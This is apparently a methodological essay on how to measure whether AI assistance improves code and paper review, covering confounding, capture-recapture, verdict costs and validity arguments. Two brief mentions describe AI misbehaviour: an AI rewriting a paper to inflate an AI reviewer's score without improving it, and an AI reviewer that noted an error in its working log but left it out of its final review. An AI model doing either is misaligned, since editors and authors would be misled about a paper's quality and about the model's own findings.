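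Even with this check, a later fix is a crude sign of an escaped defect. A fix followed about 45 percent of pull requests within a week, and many of these fixes must have concerned unrelated bugs. To get a more precise count, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), another study of AI-written code, uses human checks and an AI judge to verify that a fix relates to the earlier change. This should remove many false links, but it cannot count defects that nobody has fixed.

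### Which changes get an AI review?

Suppose a company records escaped defects perfectly but lets developers decide when to use an AI reviewer. They might request it mainly for risky changes. In the invented example below, defects escape review in 10 percent of risky changes and 2 percent of routine ones, and the AI has no effect on either rate.

| | Risky changes | Routine changes | Changes with an escaped defect |
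|---|---|---|---|
| With AI review | 800 | 200 | 84 (8.4%) |
| Without AI review | 200 | 800 | 36 (3.6%) |

The AI appears to more than double the number of escaped defects. If developers had used it mainly on routine changes, it would have appeared to prevent more than half of escaped defects. This is confounding, because a third factor, the riskiness of the change, affects both whether developers use the AI and how many defects escape.

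Real projects do select changes in this way. Zhong and colleagues found that, in projects that adopted AI gradually, the earlier AI reviewers took part in routine maintenance at twice the rate of other changes, whereas later AI agents took part more often in new features. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that people are also selective about which AI-written changes they review. Among projects that accept some changes without review, 69 percent of AI-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of AI-written bug fixes.

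Researchers can compare risky changes with other risky changes, but only if the records show which ones were risky. A developer may request an AI review because something about the code seems wrong, and no database records that suspicion. Random assignment solves this problem because it does not depend on anything the developer knows.

Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. If they randomise individual changes, each reviewer handles some with AI comments and some without. The comparison is precise because the same people work under both conditions. But a reviewer who has spent months with the AI may have learned from its comments or become less thorough, and will bring those habits to the changes without AI. The comparison misses any effect that the two conditions share.

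Randomising people gives each reviewer time to develop habits with or without the AI. It works less well if they review one another's code on the same website, where the AI's comments are visible to everyone. Randomising whole teams prevents most of this contact and includes changes in how colleagues divide the work. The disadvantage is that pull requests within a team resemble one another, so each one adds less information. Statisticians divide the number of observations by

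1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of pull requests per team and *ρ* is the correlation between pull requests from the same team. With 20 teams, 200 pull requests each and a correlation of just 0.02, the 4,000 pull requests provide about as much information as 800 independent ones.

Escaped defects are also rare, so a trial must be large even if researchers randomise individual changes. Suppose a defect surfaces after 2 percent of changes and AI review reduces this to 1.6 percent. A trial would need about 17,000 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Beko's three projects produced far fewer changes, but Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands a day.

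Even a perfect randomised trial measures only the outcome its researchers chose, such as resolved comments. If they count escaped defects, random assignment makes it less important that many never surface. For example, if 40 percent of escaped defects surface in each group, a 20 percent fall in surfaced defects means a 20 percent fall in all escaped defects. This inference fails if the AI mostly catches defects that users would soon have noticed.

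### Estimating the defects nobody found

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of hidden defects from the overlap between the defects two reviewers find. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If half are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

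In code review, suppose that one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer found half of the defects that the first had found. If they also found half of all the defects, their 15 imply a total of 30. In general, if the reviewers find *n₁* and *n₂* defects and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different defects, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently. Suppose instead that the second reviewer sees the first one's comments before starting, and that 14 of the 15 defects the second reviewer reports are ones the first had already found.

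| | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work independently | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Second reviewer sees the first one's comments | 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 |

The second pair found four fewer defects, yet their review appears almost complete. An AI's comments can also make a review look more complete than it is if two colleagues both read them before reviewing a change, because anchoring makes their reviews more alike. A company that measures review quality by the overlap between reviewers' findings could then conclude that the AI had nearly eliminated hidden defects, when it had only made the reviewers agree more often.

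Even when reviewers work independently, the formula can underestimate the total if some defects are easier to find than others. For example, there might be 20 easy defects that each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding. Two reviewers would each find about 20 defects, and about 16 of these would be the same. The formula would then give a total of about 24, although the true number is 40. The estimate is too low because the reviewers overlap heavily on the easy defects, while both miss most of the hard ones.

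False alarms and differences in expertise raise the estimate instead. If five of the second reviewer's 15 reports were wrong, that reviewer found only ten real defects, all shared with the first, and the estimate should have been 20 instead of 30. An AI may also look for different problems than a person does. If a person reports 20 defects, an AI reports 15 and they share only two, the estimate is 150. Before accepting that estimate, researchers should check whether the AI's other 13 reports are real defects and whether a person would also look for defects of that kind.

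The estimate is also rough. If one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 in common, those counts are compatible with any total from 25 to about 36, even when every assumption holds. Capture-recapture is more useful for a large collection of changes than for a single one. To apply it to AI-assisted review, a company could give a random sample of changes to a second reviewer who cannot see comments from the AI or the first reviewer.

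### Designs between the laboratory and the field

Researchers can measure more than ordinary records contain without moving review into a laboratory.

| Design | How it works | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert insertion | Researchers slip known defects into everyday work | Detection rate under working conditions | Researchers choose the defects, and secrecy is difficult |
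| Shadow review | An AI reviews everyday changes, but nobody sees its comments | How many real defects the AI finds that people miss | Shows nothing about how people respond to the comments |
| Delayed audit | Experts re-examine a random sample of changes months later | Escaped defects, including many that never surfaced | Expensive and slow, and the experts also miss some |

When researchers covertly insert defects into reviewers' routine work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, they know how many they inserted and can calculate the share that reviewers catch. A delayed audit instead uses naturally occurring defects, so researchers don't have to decide what a representative defect looks like.

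A shadow review is an easy way to check whether an AI catches defects that reviewers miss. Suppose that reviewers catch 50 of 100 real defects, and the AI's hidden comments identify 30 of the other 50. If reviewers accepted every correct comment and searched as carefully as before, they would catch 80. The company could then show reviewers the comments on a random half of its code changes. If they catch 65 percent of the defects in that half, the AI has added only 15 of a potential 30 percentage points. Reviewers must have rejected correct comments, searched less carefully, or both. The 80 percent figure is not a strict maximum, since a comment about one bug can also lead a reviewer to another.

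The experts in an audit should not know which changes had AI comments. They should first examine the code without seeing any later bug reports, so that they can find defects that have caused no trouble yet. They should then examine it again with the reports to catch defects they overlooked.

An audit could also check whether the number of defects that surface in a trial is a good guide to how many escaped. In a trial with 17,000 changes per group, surfaced defects might fall from 340 without AI to 272 with it. If an audit shows that 40 percent of escaped defects surfaced in each group, the total number of escaped defects fell from 850 to 680. But if only 32 percent surfaced in the AI group, that group's total was also 850, and the AI changed which defects escaped but not how many. Reliably distinguishing 40 percent from 32 percent would require more than 500 escaped defects from each group.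 If one change in 20 contains such a defect, the experts would have to examine over 10,000 changes per group. They could examine fewer by sampling more heavily from the kinds of change where defects are most common and weighting the results accordingly.

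## Does catching more defects lead to better decisions?

A company cannot judge its reviewers' decisions from their catch rate alone, even if it knows that rate exactly. A reviewer who blocks every change stops every defect but also prevents the company from releasing anything. Decision quality also depends on how many sound changes reviewers block, how long they take, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

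### The expected cost of a verdict

Let *p* be the prevalence of defective changes, *H* the share of defective changes that a reviewer blocks, and *F* the share of sound changes that the reviewer blocks. Merging a defective change costs *M*, wrongly blocking a sound one costs *W*, and the time spent on each review costs *T*. The expected cost per change is then

*p*(1 − *H*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*FW* + *T*

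Decisions are better when this cost is lower. In the invented example below, a reviewer judges 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious defect. A miss costs ten times as much as a wrongful block, and review time is the same with and without AI.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes blocked | 30 of 50 (60%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Sound changes blocked | 47.5 of 950 (5%) | 114 of 950 (12%) |
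| Cost of misses, at 10 each | 200 | 150 |
| Cost of wrongful blocks, at 1 each | 47.5 | 114 |
| Total cost | 247.5 | 264 |

The reviewer with AI stops more defects and still makes slightly worse decisions. The five extra catches come with 66.5 extra wrongful blocks, so the AI is worth having only if a miss costs more than about 13.3 times as much as a wrongful block. In general, the break-even point is

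*M*/*W* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (rise in *F*)/(rise in *H*)

A study that reports only detection rates gives at most the rise in *H*. However, a company needs only a rough estimate of the time it loses to each kind of error. If a serious defect typically wastes a week of work and a wrongful block wastes an hour, the ratio is about 40 to 1 and the choice is easy.

The break-even point also depends on prevalence. If half the changes were defective, as in many laboratory tests, the same AI would be worthwhile even if a miss were only 0.7 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If one change in a hundred were defective, a miss would have to be 69 times as harmful as a wrongful block. A test with many defects therefore makes an AI that raises more alarms seem more worthwhile than it is in practice, where most alarms are wrong because defects are rare.

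Small differences in review time can determine whether the AI reduces the total loss. If a wrongful block wastes two hours and the AI saves two minutes per review, the time saved over 1,000 changes offsets about 17 wrongful blocks. This lowers the total loss with the AI to 247.3, just below the loss without it. If reading the AI's comments instead adds two minutes per review, a miss would have to be 16.6 times as harmful as a wrongful block before the AI reduced the total loss.

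Even where the AI lowers the total cost, asking the unaided reviewer to be stricter might lower it more. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block, the total falls from 447.5 to 414 with the AI. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, a reviewer with these unaided scores who blocked 12 percent of sound changes would stop about 77 percent of defective ones, and the total would fall to about 349. In this example, the AI made the reviewer more willing to block changes and slightly worse at telling defective ones from sound ones.

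### From noticing a defect to blocking the change

The formula counts blocked changes, whereas a defect-detection test counts reported defects. Shen and colleagues recorded both for the same reviews. Three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, reviewed 90 code changes that AI agents had written to fix bugs in Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers labelled 55 wrong, mostly because they failed stronger tests. The models could run code, and they gave each change a pass or fail with written feedback. The table covers all 495 reviews of the 55 wrong changes.

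| What the review said about the defect | Change rejected | Change accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Named it | 146 | 111 |
| Named it in part | 23 | 64 |
| Did not name it | 36 | 115 |
| Total | 205 | 290 |

The AI named the defect in 52 percent of these reviews, which would be its score on a detection test. But it accepted the change in 43 percent of the reviews where it named the defect. In 36 reviews, the AI rejected a wrong change without naming the defect the researchers had in mind, although it probably described another real defect in some of them.

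A reviewer could reasonably name a defect and still accept the change if the defect didn't matter. This may apply to 32 of the 55 wrong changes, for which an AI that classified the failing tests judged that the original bug report did not require the behaviour tested. AI models also did all the classification behind the table, without human validation. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product reviews code in this way.

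Rejections of sound changes are just as hard to classify. In 18 of the 27, the AI's main complaint described a real defect that the official fix also had. A detection test might count these complaints as hits, although the researchers counted the rejections as false alarms.

Two improvements that look alike when one considers only wrong changes can differ under the cost formula. When Shen and colleagues raised the effort of Claude Opus 5.5 from low to high, it accepted 25 wrong changes instead of 37 and still rejected only two of the 35 sound ones. Apart from the price, which rose from about 4 to 12 cents per review, this is an improvement no matter how bad a miss is. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 35 wrong changes instead of 43 when its effort rose from low to medium, but it rejected seven sound ones instead of two. If one change in six is wrong, roughly the share the researchers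 calculated for Django, medium effort is better only if a miss is at least 4.9 times as bad as a wrongful block.

The effect of catching a defect also depends on what happens after the review. A person who wrote the change and reads the feedback may fix the defect before merging, even if the reviewer approved the change, but the feedback has no effect if an automatic gate uses only the verdict. A reviewer can also find a defect and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer of research papers, reports that the AI sometimes recorded a paper's error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

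Catching more defects may also not improve decisions because defects differ in severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in research papers and labeled them subtle, clear or blatant. The subtle errors included a typo, and the blatant ones included an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. They reported detection rates for each level, but the scale mixes how easy an error is to see with how much it matters. In real papers and programs, a tiny slip can invalidate the whole work, and only its consequences should affect the verdict. More detections may also mean more trivial ones, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

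Reviewers do more than look for defects. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out a paper's novelty and significance because they are harder to quantify, yet a journal may rightly reject a flawless paper that adds nothing new. In code review, a reviewer may ask for a simpler design that colleagues can maintain more easily, or learn how the payment system works by reading a change to it. A company that values these benefits could include them in the cost formula as negative costs. If reviewers rely on the AI's comments and stop reading the code closely, the company could lose some of this shared knowledge while its detection rate rises.

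### What journal reviewers find and what they recommend

Medical journals began testing their human reviewers with planted errors long before AI review existed. Several of these studies recorded both the errors each reviewer reported and the reviewer's recommendation. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal, who missed about two thirds of them on average.

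| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

Reviewers who found more errors were more likely to recommend rejection. Finding the errors may have led them to reject the paper, but a reviewer who dislikes a paper from the first page may also list more faults to justify rejecting it.

In another test from 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the British Medical Journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The BMJ reports that 221 responded. They spotted a median of two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16 percent spotted none. The researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers. This had no significant effect on how many weaknesses the reviewers commented on, but it roughly halved their odds of recommending rejection. The estimate is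 imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), but it suggests that reviewers' recommendations can change without a change in how many defects they detect.

The largest of these studies is a randomised trial of training for the same journal's reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) sent each participant three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a control group got no training. On the second paper, the control group found on average 2.1 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 3.0 and the home-study group 3.1. Rejection was recommended by 76 percent of the control group, 84 percent of the workshop group and 92 percent of the home-study group.

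Every paper in the trial was poor enough that rejection was the right recommendation, so training appears to have improved both detection and decisions. But it may simply have made people harsher. Because the trial included no sound papers, *p* in the cost formula was 1, which removes wrongful rejections from the calculation.

Results for the third paper, about six months later, give some support to this suspicion. Once the researchers adjusted for first reviews and multiple testing, the groups no longer differed significantly in the number of errors they found. Yet 91 percent of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74 percent of the control group. A lasting fall in the response criterion for rejecting papers would produce this pattern, as would a small lasting gain in detection. The trial could not confirm such a gain, but the trained groups still found about half an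 error more than the control group.

Reviewers who missed two thirds of the errors still usually reached the right verdict. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that participants found an average of only 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer with a 30 percent chance of finding each of nine errors, independently of the others, has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Schroter and colleagues also suggest in their 2004 paper that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. The detection rate therefore understates how well these reviewers decided. If a code change has a single bug, a reviewer with the same 30 percent chance of finding it would have no reason to block the change 70 percent of the time.

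Papers with a single planted flaw are a harder test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

### AI reviewers' comments and AI reviewers' scores

Most tests of AI reviewers on research papers measure only detection. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling the systems' comments would catch more errors but also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, so an editor can't tell whether the 22 additional errors are worth the time needed to check everything else the systems reported. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies of their papers and report rates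 below 10 percent for most systems. Neither study recorded whether the AI would have accepted the paper.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) recorded both the errors that models found and the scores they gave. Two open models reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and Alharbi planted 145 errors in copies of 55 of them. With ordinary instructions, the models found 12.1 percent of the errors. An added instruction to check claims against the results and figures raised this to 22.2 percent. The models are weaker than current leading ones, so these rates are weak evidence of what AI can find now. The scores the models gave the papers are more relevant here.

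Human reviewers gave the unaltered papers an average score of 3.4 out of 10 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. The AI reviewers' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, including the rejected papers. Alharbi also asked one of the models to act as editor and accept or reject each paper after reading it and two AI reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 percent of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the AI reviewers' scores were so high, that rule must have accepted almost every paper, and the AI editor probably did too. Finding more errors would not improve the decisions of an editor that accepts almost everything. The AI editor saw only reviews written with the ordinary instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the higher detection rate would have changed any decisions.

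A model's instructions affect how well it detects errors, partly because looking for errors and reviewing a paper are different tasks. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for locating errors in papers, reports that in earlier work, models such as GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review a paper as a whole and better when asked specifically for errors. A test that asks specifically for errors can therefore overstate how many errors will influence a verdict.

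*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that human scores predicted conference acceptance better than AI scores did, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.71 across 8,015 papers. But this comparison favours the humans, because conference organisers normally consult the human scores when they decide. If they had consulted the AI scores instead, those scores might have predicted acceptance better, without either set becoming a better guide to the papers' quality. The same work describes how an AI can rewrite a paper to raise its AI score without improving the science, so the score can rise even if every defect remains.

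Experts' opinions of the reviews are another possible measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged reviews by GPT-5.2 to be at least as good as the top-rated human review for 48.6 percent of papers. The AI raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer but was less often correct. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2's strengths more than offset its errors. Whether they do depends on how much harm a false criticism does, which may be little if the author can easily answer it and a lot if it leads to the paper's rejection. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a survey about AI reviews at another conference received 5,834 responses and likewise found that people considered the reviews helpful. Neither result shows whether an editor with those reviews would choose better papers.

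### Do people decide better with an AI's advice?

People advised by an AI can make better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the AI would. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Adding the AI helped when people alone outperformed it, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

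To study the reasons, researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) proposes two rates for sequential designs, in which people may change their first verdict after seeing the AI's advice. One is how often people correct a wrong first verdict when the AI is right, and the other is how often they keep a right one when the AI is wrong.

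Suppose a programmer judges 200 changes in this way. The table assumes that the programmer never changes a verdict the AI agrees with.

| First verdict and AI's advice | Changes | Correct final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 130 |
| Programmer wrong, AI right | 40 | 28 |
| Programmer right, AI wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

The programmer accepts good advice 70 percent of the time and resists bad advice 60 percent of the time. Alone, the programmer would have judged 150 changes correctly. With the advice, the programmer judges 170 correctly, the same number as the AI would have alone. To beat the AI, the programmer has to gain more by resisting its bad advice than they lose by rejecting its good advice.

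Outperforming the AI alone becomes harder as the AI improves. If the programmer was right and the AI wrong on only five changes, a programmer who resisted all five pieces of bad advice would still have to follow more than 87.5 percent of the good advice in the 40 other disagreements. That is hard to do without simply deferring to the AI, because people don't know in advance which advice is good. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found is therefore unsurprising, and it may be more common with today's stronger models. A company may still want to keep its reviewers to prevent rare disasters or to take responsibility for a decision in a way that an AI cannot.

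The two rates are limited measures of decision quality because they count all wrong verdicts equally, although missing a security hole may do far more harm than blocking a sound change. Researchers should at least calculate them separately for defective and sound changes. Deciding alone first may also keep people from being anchored by the tool's comments, so the results may not apply to a tool that shows its comments from the start.

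Few studies of AI-assisted review measure decisions against a known right answer. In a small test by McAleese and colleagues, an AI's critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the correct program from a pair. The experiment with 385 participants also had known right answers, but it had no unaided group for comparison.

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Under one policy, reviewers could not use language models; under the other, they could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under one policy and 26.5 percent under the other, and average scores were almost identical. Reviewers who could use language models wrote slightly longer reviews, which the senior reviewers supervising the process rated slightly higher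 (by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5).

This is good evidence that allowing limited help did not make reviewers noticeably harsher or more lenient, but weak evidence about whether they chose better papers. Two groups could each accept 27 papers out of 100 and have only half of those in common, and nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The trial also compared policies rather than actual use and non-use of AI. In a survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use.

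Studies of reviewers at work can also record whether advice changes what they write. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 20,000 reviews at another conference, in which 27 percent of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which reviews had been revised found the new versions more informative. Measuring these changes comes closer to measuring decisions than counting AI comments does, but a reviewer may write a more informative review and still reach the same verdict.

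### When detection can stand in for decisions

Despite these gaps, detection is still worth measuring. A defect has to be noticed before anyone can fix it, and a trial that counts escaped defects may need tens of thousands of changes. Medical researchers also use intermediate measures. The main outcome of the MASAI trial was interval cancers, although screening is meant to prevent deaths.

Whether catching more defects leads to better decisions depends on how many of the extra finds make a difference. Suppose an AI helps reviewers report 20 more real defects per 1,000 changes. Ten are serious enough to need fixing before release, developers fix eight of those, and automated tests would have caught two of the eight anyway. The AI has then prevented the release of six serious defects. If it also causes 60 false alarms that take 15 minutes each to resolve, the team spends two and a half hours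 on false alarms for each defect prevented, which most companies would gladly accept. With 600 false alarms, the team would spend 25 hours per defect, and whether that is worthwhile would depend on the product.

Researchers can check much of this within an ordinary defect-detection test. They can include sound changes and ask reviewers for a verdict on every change as well as a list of defects. Before the study, experts who do not know how the AI performs can decide which defects should block a change. The researchers can then calculate how often reviewers who reported a blocking defect also blocked the change. If that rate is high and similar with and without AI, and reviewers block no more sound changes with the AI, a higher detection rate is a good sign of better decisions. A higher detection rate would be a poor sign of better decisions if reviewers with AI reported more defects but still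 approved the changes, as Claude often did in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

When test programs contain several defects each, researchers should also count the programs in which a reviewer found at least one serious defect, because one is enough to justify blocking the change. If an AI raises the number of serious defects found from three to five in a program that the reviewer would have blocked anyway, the verdict stays the same. The program's author still benefits from learning about all five at once, since the other two may otherwise come up only in a second review or after release.

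## How far may a study's claims go?

A study that records verdicts and false alarms supports a wider claim than one that only counts detected bugs, yet both may conclude that "AI assistance improves code review." One way to check such a claim is argument-based validation, developed by the educational testing researcher Michael Kane. Researchers start with the claim they want to make and work out what must be true for the scores to support it.

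### Working back from the claim

Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of a score, and that more ambitious claims need more evidence. Messick had already made much of this argument, but Kane added a procedure, which *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* divides into two steps. Researchers first write down how they intend to interpret and use the scores, including every inference from the scores to a decision. They then evaluate the evidence for each inference.

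Suppose a company wants to buy an AI tool because assisted reviewers found seven of ten planted bugs and unaided reviewers found five. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four inferences in Kane's approach, any of which may fail. In the company's case, they would be:

1. Scoring. The marks reflect what reviewers actually found. Graders who don't know which reviewers had the tool, and who agree with one another, are evidence for this.
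2. Generalisation. The reviewers would get similar scores on other bugs and programs of the same kind. This needs a reasonably large number of both.
3. Extrapolation. The gain in the test also occurs at work. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning the tool's comments to everyday code changes.
4. Decision. The gain at work justifies buying the tool, considering its price, the false alarms, the time it takes and alternatives such as a second human reviewer.

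A study may support a useful claim even if its evidence does not support the last inference. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies the four inferences to a checklist for people learning to set up a surgical robot. Independent raters agreed on the scores, but there was only partial evidence that the scores reflect practice in real operations. The researchers concluded that teachers could use the checklist to give trainees feedback, but that its scores did not yet justify accreditation.

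Some testing specialists object to parts of this approach. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the single word "validity" confuses support for what a score means with support for how people use it. According to *The interpretation-use argument*, Schilling criticizes Kane's approach as too flexible to be practical. Researchers must indeed decide for themselves which inferences matter most and how much evidence is enough. Studies of review can easily accommodate Cizek's objection by stating two separate claims, since "Reviewers find more bugs with this tool" can be well supported even if "Companies should buy this tool" is not.

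### What each kind of evidence adds

The table shows how far researchers may extend the claim "AI assistance improves code review" as they add evidence. Each row applies when reviewers were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, the results favour the tool, and the evidence in the rows above is also available.

| Evidence | Widest claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on known defects | "These programmers reported more of the planted bugs in these programs when they had this tool's comments." | Other kinds of bug |
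| Defects that represent those in real changes | "In a test, programmers like these report more of the bugs that occur in code like this when they use the tool." | They may only have become readier to report |
| False alarms on sound code | "In a test, the tool makes such programmers better at telling defective code from sound code." | Rare defects, deadlines and familiar code |
| Working conditions | "At companies like these, reviewers catch a larger share of defects in everyday work when they use the tool." | Some catches may not matter |
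| Outcomes and costs | "Teams like these release fewer serious defects with the tool, and the benefit is worth the cost." | Other tools, later versions and other companies |

Only the last claim comes close to the original sentence, and it still concerns one tool. The claim in the third row also depends on the false alarms. If they rise as much as a lower response criterion would predict, the study can make only the claim in the second row and has to report the additional false alarms next to the hits.

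Researchers don't always have to work through the rows in order. A randomised trial that counts serious escaped defects and costs at work can support the last claim without a laboratory test. The rows matter when researchers want to draw conclusions about work from a test score. A realistic setting doesn't ensure that a study measures the right thing. The researchers at Beko studied real pull requests, but they counted comments that developers marked as resolved, which doesn't support even the claim that reviewers found more bugs.

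### Three claims rewritten

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for limiting a study's claims. Researchers fill in the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. They then state the scope beyond which generalisation needs more evidence. If a claim doesn't fit the template, the researchers have typically inferred too much. Researchers studying AI-assisted review should also state the kinds of defect and the version of the tool.

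Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) made a similar proposal for psychology in *Constraints on Generality*. They wanted every empirical paper to state which populations its findings should apply to and why. Other researchers would then know what to sample when they repeat the study and which limits to test.

The first claim comes from an experiment. Tufano and colleagues write in their conclusion that starting from ChatGPT's reviews "leads to less severe issues being identified compared to manual reviews". A reader could take this to mean that developers missed severe defects they would otherwise have found, but the median developer reported half of the planted defects with or without GPT-4's review. A bounded version would be:

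In an experiment, professional developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted defects, mostly maintainability problems. Each condition had 24 reviews. Developers who started from a review by the GPT-4 version in ChatGPT Plus reported about the same share of the planted defects as those who started without one. The estimated difference is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

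The second is a claim that somebody might base on the closing times at Beko: "AI reviewers slow teams down." The study supports this instead:

In three software projects at Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced a review bot based on GPT-4. The average rose in two of the projects and fell in the third. The researchers had no comparison group over the same period and did not count escaped defects.

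The rewritten version no longer says that the bot caused the delay. Readers can still learn from it that introducing such a bot does not guarantee faster reviews.

The third claim is "AI now finds more bugs than human reviewers", which a reader might infer from CRBugBench. The bounded version describes a known-defect detection rate for an AI working alone:

Claude Opus 5 reviewed 1,000 past code changes from 98 popular GitHub projects. Each change contained a known bug. The model named the bug in its first five comments in 80 percent of cases where a human reviewer had caught it and in 64 percent of cases where reviewers had let it through. The researchers did not count wrong comments.

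The benchmark cannot support a comparison with humans because its human score of 50 percent results from how the researchers selected the bugs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to tests of machine-learning models, treats the step from a score on a set of benchmarks to the same score on the underlying task as an inference that needs support. A claim about people who use the model needs a further inference.

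Bounded claims are long, so their limits are easily lost in summary. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that, in AI evaluation in general, an argument may justify one interpretation of a score without ensuring that people keep to it once the result appears in papers and on online platforms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the title name the study design, the population, the AI tool and the comparison, which would at least put some of the limits where everyone sees them. Its authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

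### Finding no difference

Tufano and colleagues also conclude that the current state of the art "does not lead to a higher number of injected issues being identified". This claim is too strong even for their own programs, because a study can fail to find a difference that exists.

They used a regression to estimate how GPT-4's review changed the odds that a developer reported a planted defect, which are the chance of reporting it divided by the chance of missing it. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated change was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio (the odds with GPT-4's review divided by the odds without it) is therefore

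exp(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) = 0.50 to 1.98

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the review made no difference. If an unaided developer has a 50 percent chance of reporting a defect, the interval for a developer with the review runs from 33 to 66 percent. The data are therefore compatible with the AI review leading developers to report anywhere from a third fewer defects to a third more. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have been too small, but their conclusions do not reflect this.

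The MASAI trial only had to rule out a large increase in interval cancers. To show that two conditions are practically equivalent, researchers must rule out large differences in both directions. If a difference of up to five percentage points in the detection rate doesn't matter, the 90 percent confidence interval in a standard equivalence test would have to lie entirely between 45 and 55 percent. Given the standard error above, this would take roughly 200 reviews per condition even if the estimated difference were zero. For an 80 percent chance of passing the test when the true difference is zero, researchers would need about 630 per condition.

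The same problem affects the results on time. Tufano and colleagues write that their finding "debunks one of the motivations for automated code review", namely saving time. Their experiment gave no reason to expect a saving, but they could debunk the idea only by ruling out any saving large enough to matter.

### Twenty-four runs on eight files

A positive result can also look more certain than it is if researchers count the same evidence several times. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a single-author preprint about AI reviewers working without people, gives a clear example. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran each of several versions of a review system three times on each file. In one version, two AI models reviewed the code once. In another, each model then revised its own findings in a second pass, without seeing the other model's findings.

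The table shows in how many of the three runs each version found the planted defect.

| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 of 24 |
| Two passes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 of 24 |

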